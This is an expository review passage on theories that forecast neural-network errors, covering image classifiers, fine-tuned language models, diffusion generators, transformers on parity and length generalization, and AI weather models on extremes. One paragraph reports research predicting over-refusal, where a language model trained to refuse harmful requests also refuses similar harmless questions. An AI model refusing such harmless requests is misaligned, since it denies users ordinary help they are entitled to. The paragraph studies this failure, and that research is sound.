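*Neural Expansion* (2026) also tries to explain individual classifications by trained networks. It measures how far one can move from a training example in a given direction before the predicted class changes. A training example covers a test input if the network predicts the same class at every point on the straight line between them. The study counted the training examples of the predicted class that covered each test input, for several architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

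Coverage was high for misclassified inputs as well as correct ones, so it doesn't predict where errors occur. This follows partly from the definition. The network assigns the predicted class to the test input and usually to the training example too, so coverage only measures whether the prediction changes between them. For example, if the network classifies an eight as a nine, the prediction can stay nine along the lines from that eight to hundreds of nines in the training set.

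Coverage was above 80% in networks trained on ordinary labels but only 17–24% in those trained on random ones. The researchers also changed coverage by adding a term to the loss. On MNIST, test accuracy fell from 87.4% to 75.2% when they reduced coverage and rose to 89.0% when they increased it. This causal evidence is weaker than it looks, because the term that reduced coverage rewarded confident wrong answers on altered training images, which could harm accuracy in other ways.

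In a version of MNIST where the most common digit had about 79 times as many examples as the rarest, the network mostly mistook rare digits for common ones. The common digits also had much wider coverage. Coverage can therefore predict errors for groups of digits, but so can the number of training examples in each class.

### Spectral bias in image classifiers

In experiments on simple functions, networks learned slowly varying patterns first. This is harder to measure in an image classifier because a Fourier transform over thousands of pixel dimensions would need far too many samples, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used two indirect methods.

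The first experiment softened the labels of training images by an amount that rose and fell as a wave with the norm of the image, a measure of its overall brightness, and recorded when the network began to fit the wave. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but did not fit the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given wave more readily.

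The second method blended one test image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how quickly the network's output changed along the way. During training on CIFAR-10, the output came to vary more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. The difference between these two rates was larger in more accurate networks, whether their accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training.

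Slow variation therefore doesn't always indicate good generalization. A good classifier should give a steady answer as one dog blends into another, but change its answer sharply as a dog blends into a lorry. A measure that averages over both kinds of blend could miss the difference between a good network and a bad one. Most blended images also look like double exposures, so a network may behave differently on them than on real photographs.

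The ImageNet results come closer to a prediction about groups of images. The output of ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, varied faster within classes whose images were more diverse. Spectral bias suggests that these classes should be harder to learn because they require a more complicated function. But the experiment compared diversity only with how fast the output varied, not with each class's error rate, so it supports only part of that prediction.

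### Errors and image frequency

Image frequency, which describes the detail within one picture, gives a more direct way to predict errors on damaged photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added a faint wave pattern to test images and measured the classifier's error rate. They repeated this for each frequency to map which frequencies the classifier was sensitive to.

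On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Training on images with random noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies, but more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect. This suggests that both methods should help when the damage to an image is mainly fine detail, such as grain, and hurt when it is a broad change, such as fog or low contrast.

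Yin and colleagues tested the pattern on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of simulated damage. These methods tended to improve accuracy more when high frequencies made up a larger share of the damage. The paper also cites an earlier result in which adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the images with the most severe contrast changes. Someone who knew what kind of damage to expect could use this pattern to predict whether the methods would help, without labels for the new images, although the pattern comes from measurement and not from kernel theory.

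The pattern did not hold when Yin and colleagues tried to use it to protect a classifier against fog. They created random noise with the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency and added it to the training images. The classifier became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy in fog fell.

| Severity of fog | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with fog-like noise |
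|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

One possible reason is that the noise matches fog only in the strength of each frequency. In fog, the waves also line up to form smooth patches. A map made by adding one wave at a time cannot show how a classifier responds to combinations of waves, so it can be accurate for single waves and still wrongly predict the effect of a real kind of damage.

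### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

The kernel approximation is more likely to hold when training barely changes a network. Fine-tuning may meet this condition because a pretrained language model already has many of the features it needs. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), using RoBERTa-base, a model with more than 100 million parameters. They used 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

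Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, as the model had done in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model completed a short sentence after the review with either "great" or "terrible". They prove that if wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving such a task before fine-tuning, fine-tuning becomes linear as the width grows. The initial errors shrink, so the weights have to move very little.

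Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of these, fine-tuning also met two tests for kernel behaviour: a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel changed by less than a set amount. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, and the first is loose, since an approximation that recovers half of the improvement can still make many mistakes that the fine-tuned model doesn't. The results are good evidence that linear theory captures much of the training on some tasks, but they don't show that it predicts answers to individual questions.

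The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On film reviews with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel method reached 89.2%. On question classification, where the prompt was only a colon, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel method reached 77.8%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the colon gave the model too little information about the task.

This explanation doesn't fit every case, so good initial performance alone is not a reliable sign that the linear theory will work. On two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model did much better than chance before fine-tuning, but the kernel method fell well short of the fine-tuned model. On two other sentence-pair tasks, the pretrained model was close to chance, but the kernel method could match fine-tuning.

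Designers can also encourage linear behaviour by penalising the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained ones. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning with this penalty is equivalent to learning with the NTK. The theory is therefore more applicable to models trained this way, but ordinary fine-tuning may move the weights further.

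### How training on one prompt changes other answers

Even if the kernel changes over a whole training run, it can describe a single step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use it to calculate how a step on one example changes a model's answer to another. For small steps,

change in log-probabilities at x ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′).

Here x′ is the training example, η is the step size, and G is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the target. The empirical NTK, K, determines how a training step on x′ changes the model's raw scores at x, and the matrix A converts those changes into changes in log-probabilities.

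Suppose a digit classifier trains on an image of a four and initially gives it probabilities of 0.6 for "four", 0.3 for "nine" and 0.1 for everything else. The training step raises the score for "four" and lowers the other two. A similar-looking nine might start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If ηK is 0.5 for matching classes and 0 otherwise, the same step raises the nine's probability of being labeled "four" to 0.26 and lowers its probability of being labeled "nine" to 0.64. Training on nines pushes in the opposite direction, but the two digits remain easier to confuse than digits with dissimilar gradients.

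Ren and Sutherland found this pattern in a LeNet trained on MNIST. The network gave unusually high probabilities to the wrong digit in similar-looking pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. This supports a group prediction about which classes a network will confuse, although most people could guess the same pairs by looking at the digits.

The calculation is less obvious for language models, where similarity depends on the response as well as the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that learning the answer to one question can make a model more likely to use phrases or facts from that answer when answering another. They hypothesize that this explains some of the false statements that appear after fine-tuning.

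They make a more definite prediction about training that lowers the probability of unwanted responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. If the rejected response was already unlikely, lowering its probability further mainly raises the probability of whichever response was most likely before. The table shows one step of size 1 applied directly to the scores of four possible responses, with no preferred response to raise.

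| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 81% |
| B | 20% | 14% |
| C | 8% | 5% |
| D, the rejected response | 2% | 0.4% |

B and C lose probability although the training example contains no evidence against them. This happens even if C is the response the designers want. In language-model experiments, Ren and Sutherland found that all the responses they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones. They suggest that the probability moves to whatever was already most likely, which might explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat the same phrases.

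The formula covers only one training step, so forecasting a whole run requires another assumption. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, and they checked this on MNIST and on language models. This is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel, since all the similarities can grow together. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, where forecasting is harder because the training responses change at every iteration and can't be listed in advance.

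*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the one-step formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless prompts. If a harmless question about stopping a computer process has gradients similar to those of a harmful request, training the model to refuse the harmful request should also make it more likely to refuse the harmless question. The researchers track only the first token (word or part of a word) of each response and approximate the kernel to save memory. People can decide in advance that a harmless question deserves an answer, so a predicted refusal can also be counted as a predicted error.

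## Theories for particular architectures

Kernel theory describes very different networks by the same few quantities. A theory built for one architecture can also use that architecture's limitations to make predictions. This approach predicts individual outputs of small image generators, and it predicts which tasks a transformer will fail on when inputs are longer than its training examples.

### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

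A diffusion model turns random noise into an image. During training, its network learns to recover images from copies with different amounts of added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves in small steps towards the network's estimate of a clean image, while the noise level σ falls to zero. In the deterministic version, the starting noise fixes the final image. Predicting the model's behaviour on a single input therefore means predicting which image a particular sample of noise will produce.

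Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with the denoiser that would minimize the training loss exactly. Leaving out a rescaling, its estimate for a noisy image z is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Suppose the training set consists of two 32 × 32 images, one black (every pixel 0) and one white (every pixel 1). If the average pixel of z is 0.51, the odds in favour of white are about 1.1 to 1 when σ is 10 and about 28,000 to 1 when σ is 1. At σ = 1, the estimate is practically the white image, and each step towards it raises the odds further. With any finite training set, this feedback ends at one of the training images, so a network that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce those images.

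### Pictures assembled from patches

Convolutional networks can't learn the perfect denoiser because of how they process images. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser such a network can learn.

1. **Locality.** Each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels. The best local denoiser uses the weights above but compares only what lies inside the window, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images.
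2. **Equivariance.** A convolution applies the same calculation everywhere, so it has no information about where in the picture a window lies. The denoiser must therefore compare each window with training patches from every location.
3. **Edges.** Networks usually surround an image with zeros, which reveal the position of windows near the border. Patches at an edge or corner are compared only with training patches at the same kind of edge or corner.

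Each pixel in the finished picture has the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. With the black and white images and 3 × 3 pixel windows, the theory allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window, so stripes must be at least two pixels wide.

The theory has one fitted parameter, the width of the window, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrate against a trained network. The width changes at each stage of denoising, starting large and falling below about five pixels near the end.

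They then gave the theory and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², the share of the variation in the network's picture that the prediction accounts for. The networks were ResNets and U-Nets (which shrink an image and then enlarge it again), trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and small photographs of faces. The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each dataset, and about 0.9 for some other combinations of network and dataset. For the U-Net trained on faces, the version of the theory without equivariance fitted better, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph.

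The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory produced the same faults from the same noise. Near the end of denoising, the window is so small that parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart cannot influence each other. A region can therefore turn into a leg even if the picture already has two.

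Kamb and Ganguli's theory comes close to predicting errors on single inputs. People can recognize some of these errors, such as trousers with three legs, without a correct picture for comparison. However, Kamb and Ganguli show matching examples and don't count how many faulty pictures the theory identifies in advance. Their explanation also supports a prediction about a group of pictures, that faults should be common in those of objects whose distant parts have to agree.

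### Simpler predictors and stronger networks

Many image generators also use attention, which lets every part of a picture influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory's predictions with 100 pictures from one such network, trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² was 0.77 for their theory and 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the patches that the theory predicted.

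However, the perfect denoiser is a weak baseline. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compared several predictors with a publicly available network on each of three datasets. One predictor was the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images.

| Predictor | r² on CIFAR-10 | r² on human faces | r² on animal faces |
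|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.66 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Patch model fitted to a network | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The linear filter did better than Kamb and Ganguli's theory on CIFAR-10 and roughly matched the best patch model on faces. That patch model also depended more on trained networks than the original theory did, because Niedoba and colleagues tuned its windows to imitate a trained network and added pictures that a network had generated. The most accurate way to predict a network's picture was to train another network with a different architecture on the same data. This second network also took less computation to run than the patch models.

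Researchers disagree about why the patch theory works as well as it does. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found a preference for local information across image diffusion models, including ones that aren't purely convolutional. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that this preference comes from the images themselves. Nearby pixels in natural images tend to vary together, so even a denoiser with access to the whole image would rely mostly on nearby pixels.

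Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither explanation is sufficient. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers that shrink the image, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied training images, and with two it produced distorted faces. Using fewer channels blurred the faces, although the window and the data stayed the same. So widening the window to prevent extra limbs may lead a network to copy its training images instead.

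Levine and Weiss can predict failures exactly for simpler denoisers. A linear denoiser always generates samples from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. If the data form three separate clusters, it will also generate points in the gaps between them, no matter how long it trains.

Purely local theories may be least reliable partway through denoising. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* describes a narrow stage at which any local denoiser must fail and locates it in experiments on MNIST. The patch models that Niedoba and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 were also least accurate at intermediate noise levels, which may be the same effect.

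### Why transformers struggle with parity

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. This averaging makes some simple tasks hard to learn.

The parity task, which is also hard for networks in the lazy regime, is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 1011, the answer is yes. Changing one symbol gives 0011, 1111, 1001 or 1010, and the answer for each is no. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer, so parity has sensitivity 4 at 1011. Average sensitivity is the mean sensitivity over all strings of the same length.

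| Task | Average sensitivity, 3 symbols | Average sensitivity, 101 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 3 | 101 |
| Are most symbols 1s? | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Is the first symbol a 1? | 1 | 1 |

If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 symbols, changing one of them shifts the average by 0.001. Parity changes with every such shift, so it oscillates rapidly as a function of the average. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, regard transformers' difficulty with parity as a counterpart of spectral bias. To compute parity, a transformer must magnify these tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalization when the standard deviation is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that the magnification must grow with the length of the string.

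They also prove that this makes the network fragile. Suppose a transformer that is wide relative to its depth computes parity, answering +1 or −1, and its weights are shifted very slightly in a random direction. On long enough strings, the mean squared change in its output is at least about 1, as much as if it had always answered 0, so training would have to find almost exactly the right weights.

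In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, networks that had learned parity became steadily more fragile as the strings grew longer. Networks that had learned the majority or the first symbol were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. The theorem concerns very long strings and the shape of the loss, so it doesn't give the length at which training will fail.

Transformers can represent parity, so the obstacle is learning it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity, but constructs a four-layer transformer that does so under fairly realistic conditions.

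Sensitivity can also suggest which mistakes to expect. Hahn and Rofin assigned a random answer to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, then trained transformers on some of the strings. On the rest, the transformers' answers depended on fewer bits than the correct answers did, which resembles the preference for minimum-degree solutions. In the majority task, sensitivity is high only for strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. These strings need the most magnification, so errors may be more common on them, although the experiments didn't test this.

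### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

A related theory predicts length generalization, which means that a model trained on short inputs also works on longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, base their predictions on C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs can count earlier positions that meet a condition, add and compare counts, look back a fixed distance and use repeating patterns of positions. For example, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" in three steps:

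1. At each position, check whether the symbol immediately before it is an a.
2. Mark the position if that check succeeds and the position itself holds a b.
3. Count the marks, and accept the string if there is at least one.

A single C-RASP program works on inputs of every length. Huang and colleagues prove that if a task has such a program, an idealized learner will solve the task on longer inputs once it has trained on long enough ones. The learner picks from the transformers that answer correctly on every input up to length n/2, and its choice is nearly the simplest by a measure that includes the size of the weights and the number of layers. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple. Each wrong one fails at some length, so once n is large enough, only algorithms that are right at every length remain.

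To show that some tasks have no C-RASP program, Huang and colleagues measure how much information must pass from the first half of a string to the second. For C-RASP programs, this amount grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The number of 1s among 1,000 symbols fits into 10 bits, but copying 1,000 arbitrary binary symbols takes 1,000 bits. No C-RASP program can therefore copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers.

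The experiments used transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 150. The tasks included eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the more common symbol | Yes | Yes |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Yes |
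| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Poorly |
| Parity | No | No |
| Check whether the last symbol other than e is a b | No | No |

Huang and colleagues studied 17 regular languages. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. Older classifications of these languages by difficulty predicted the results much less accurately.

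Finding a C-RASP program for a task, or proving that none exists, used to require a separate argument each time. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether such a program exists for any regular language. The researchers tested its predictions on 125 languages, using small versions of the language model GPT-2 trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. In tests on strings of up to 500 symbols, the networks stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, but their accuracy collapsed soon after 50 symbols on the others.

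The algorithm can distinguish tasks that look almost the same. Transformers generalize on strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, but not on strings built from ab and aabb. In the second language, the next symbol can be a or b after the opening a of a block, but it must be b after aab. From either point, reading "ba" leads to the first and reading "baab" leads to the second. Recognizing the language therefore requires a memory that later symbols can set to either value, regardless of what it held before. C-RASP can't express such a memory, which is also why transformers fail on the last task in the table. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same limit to explain transformers' persistent errors on a similar memory task.

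These forecasts are impressive because they depend only on the task and the type of network. The positive results are less informative about an ordinary training run, because Yang and colleagues tried many network sizes and learning rates, kept the setting that did best on the longest strings, and plotted the best of several successful runs. Their results show that training can find a solution that generalizes to longer strings, but a particular run may not find it.

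The theory also doesn't show how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive approach its authors know of, but reports that no algorithm can calculate the required length for every C-RASP program. Researchers have proved exponential bounds on this length for a restricted version with finite precision, although transformers often need much shorter examples in practice. The paper obtains a polynomial bound by measuring length after compressing repeated parts of a string.

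### Models that reason in steps

The forecasts for parity assume that a model answers immediately. A model that writes down intermediate results can record the running parity after each symbol. For 1011, the results are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous result and the next symbol, so the sensitivity of a step doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to work this way and found little fragility even at lengths around 300.

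The same may apply to other tasks that are hard to answer at once. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that average sensitivity also grows in proportion to length for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. A proof that a transformer can't generalize on one of these tasks when it answers directly is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do if it reasons in steps. It is an even poorer guide if the model can run programs, because the model then only has to write correct code and decide to use it.

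Researchers have begun to extend the theory to written reasoning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses C*-RASP, a version of the language that also covers growing vocabularies. The paper's guarantees still assume an idealized learner.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, instead estimate the average error. They argue that the error in choosing among m possible answers grows roughly as m^(2/d), where d is the effective number of dimensions of the input. Suppose d is 4 and a question has 10,000 possible answers. In arbitrary units, the estimated error is then 100 for answering at once. If the choice is split into steps, the estimate adds up the errors of each step. Four steps with ten options each give a total of about 13, while about 13 steps with two options each give about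 19. Adding reasoning steps should therefore reduce the error up to a point and then increase it. The estimate doesn't account for a model noticing and correcting an earlier mistake.

### Known targets and small models

The patch theory predicts individual pictures, while C-RASP classifies whole tasks. Both avoid the problem of the unknown target function, which has limited most of the forecasts so far. A short program gives the right answer to any input for parity or a regular language, and common knowledge is enough to recognize a fault in a picture of trousers.

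Known targets also make a trained transformer easy to test, so C-RASP is most useful before training, or for lengths too great to test.

The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the largest current systems. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained had at most 12 layers and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task. The images that Kamb and Ganguli used were at most 32 pixels square, and even at that size their theory was less accurate for a network with attention.

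To apply C-RASP to a question put to a large language model, someone would first have to identify the formal task in the question. The task is clear when the question is whether every bracket in a long computer program has a partner, but most questions in ordinary language don't define a task so exactly. Even when the task is clear, a model may solve it by reasoning in steps or running code.

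## Failures observed in weather models and language models

AI weather models and large language models are much larger than the networks in those experiments, and people use them every day. Their failures are a harder test of the theory, though explaining a failure afterward is weaker evidence than predicting it.

An AI weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each prediction back as the next input produces longer forecasts. Most of these models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They now often beat models that simulate the physics on common measures of average accuracy.

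### Blurred detail

The first AI weather models placed large pressure systems well but made storms too weak and lost fine structure. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) attributes the missing small scales to spectral bias. In a simplified atmosphere studied in the paper, the largest waves carry about a million times as much power as the smallest, so fitting the smallest waves hardly lowers the training loss.

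This argument has a gap. The derivation concerns function frequency in a network whose input is one number, but small scales in a weather model are details within a single output map, so they involve image frequency.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give an explanation that would apply even to a perfectly trained network. Suppose the true value varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

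s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is smallest when s = ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1, while a forecast with half as much variation has an error of 0.75. Fine details are the hardest to predict, so squared error rewards the network for shrinking them most. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where the forecast puts it and where it really is. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that misplacing a thunderstorm system by 50 km costs about 1,600 times as much as misplacing a planet-sized wave by the same distance.

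Subich and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss so that shrinking fine detail no longer lowered it, then training GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, for about 26 more GPU-days. Its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. This short retraining removed most of the blur, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. The network could evidently produce fine detail once the loss no longer penalized it, which is hard to reconcile with spectral bias being the main cause.

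Meteorologists have known about the double penalty since the 1990s, so someone could have predicted the blur before training any of these models. They would have expected it in every forecast, with the most harm at small scales and long lead times. This prediction identifies which parts of the output will be wrong, but not which inputs will be harder for the model.

Newer weather models generate many possible forecasts instead of one average, but how well they reproduce small-scale variation still depends on the loss. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) found that two scores that ignore scale constrained this variation poorly, while scores that treat each scale separately did better. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), several models built up too much small-scale variation as the forecast went on. Small scales are therefore a good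 place to look for errors, where the variation may be too strong or too weak.

### Runs that last for months

Weather models fail more severely when they run far beyond the usual two weeks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that GraphCast and some versions of two other models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, eventually produced values that grew without limit. Other versions stayed bounded and looked realistic on any given day, but their ten-year averages were wrong. One of these versions had strong average winds near the equator, where the true average is close to zero.

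In their account, the network gets the small waves wrong at the first step, and the interaction between scales then carries the error into the large waves. They built a three-part remedy and tested each part separately on the simplified atmosphere.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra penalty for errors in small waves | Correct small waves after one step, but the overall error grows faster than without the penalty |
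| More accurate time-stepping | Slower error growth for about 30 days, unrealistic by day 60 |
| Both | Stable error for about 30 days, unrealistic by day 60 |
| Both, with the small waves corrected every two days during the run | Bounded error at 200 days, realistic averages over 300,000 days |

The full remedy worked, and it also gave stable ten-year runs on a coarse version of ERA5 with three variables. These results support the remedy more strongly than they support spectral bias as the cause of the instability. The penalty acts most directly on spectral bias, but used alone it made the error grow faster. The indispensable part resets the small waves to their average strength in the training data, which might help regardless of what distorted them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call spectral bias a universal cause, but they also report that GraphCast's spectral bias stays constant over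 time and that the model's instability may have another cause. Other researchers had already reported such instabilities, so this work proposed spectral bias as an explanation after the fact.

Leaving out small scales can even improve a model's forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two published versions of Pangu-Weather without changing them. The version that advances 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time, which represents faster changes, stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. In a toy model of the atmosphere, networks given only the large, slow variables had about a seventh of the error of networks given all the variables. Small-scale errors grow fastest, so a network that never represents those scales avoids passing their errors on. Someone who assumed that missing small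 scales always make forecasts worse would therefore have ranked the two versions of Pangu-Weather in the wrong order.

### Storms stronger than any in training

The cleanest test of a predicted failure involves tropical cyclones. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained FourCastNet without strong storms and then tested its forecasts of the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.

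They prepared five training sets from the years 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights.

- One set contained all the data.
- One left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.
- One was equally small but kept all the strong storms.
- The last two left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

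The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Networks trained without strong storms rarely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Networks trained on an equally small set that included strong storms did as well as those trained on the full set, so the failures weren't due to the smaller amount of training data.

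Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones, and they predicted the paths of the strong storms about equally well. Checking whether pressures fell within the training range would also have missed the problem, because the training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Winds and pressure are related differently in those storms, and training on them didn't help.

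Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better in that ocean than networks trained without any strong storms. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on everything. Performance on a strong storm therefore depends on whether the training data contain a storm of the same kind and strength anywhere in the world.

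In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but stayed below 33 mm. Rejecting every forecast above 33 mm would therefore have meant rejecting two good ones. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The study found evidence that the two successful models had learned from those storms, and no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because the study did not retrain the models without the similar storms.

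The cyclone experiment's hypothesis and test group were set before the forecasts were run, so it counts as a prediction. The theory behind it is little more than the idea that networks do badly where they have no comparable examples. It is harder to apply to a new storm than the experiment suggests, because "storms that will reach Category 5" is a group defined by an outcome nobody knows when the forecast begins. A usable version would flag storms whose current state exceeds that of every similar storm in the training data. This would catch forecasts started late, when warning time is short, but miss those started while the storm is weak.

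### Do newer weather models still fail on extremes?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models. The physics model forecast record-breaking events consistently better, which seems to confirm that AI models fail on events outside the range of their training data.

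In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unfair to compare single forecasts from a physics model with those from a network trained on squared error. The network estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is always milder than the extremes it includes. The physics model produces one possible outcome, which can be extreme. They therefore compared whole sets of forecasts for 2022, using two AI models that generate many possible outcomes. Three days ahead, the AI models' probability forecasts of record heat scored 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based set. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, against 9–21% for the AI models. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but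 the AI models still had better probability scores.

The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models had an advantage when checked against ECMWF's operational analysis, but the advantage was inconsistent against ERA5. It returned against weather station observations, where the AI models missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based set missed 62–63%.

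These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues define a record separately for each place, month and hour, so the training data will often include similar conditions elsewhere that were hotter than a local record. They acknowledge that limits on extrapolation may remain.

AI weather models were also known to underestimate peak winds in cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI model FGN located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts, but still underestimated the strongest winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, largely overcame this by also training a model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialized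 US hurricane model with a far finer grid. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from training data that understate cyclone winds. Someone who blamed spectral bias in 2023 would have correctly predicted the weak winds but been wrong about how to fix them.

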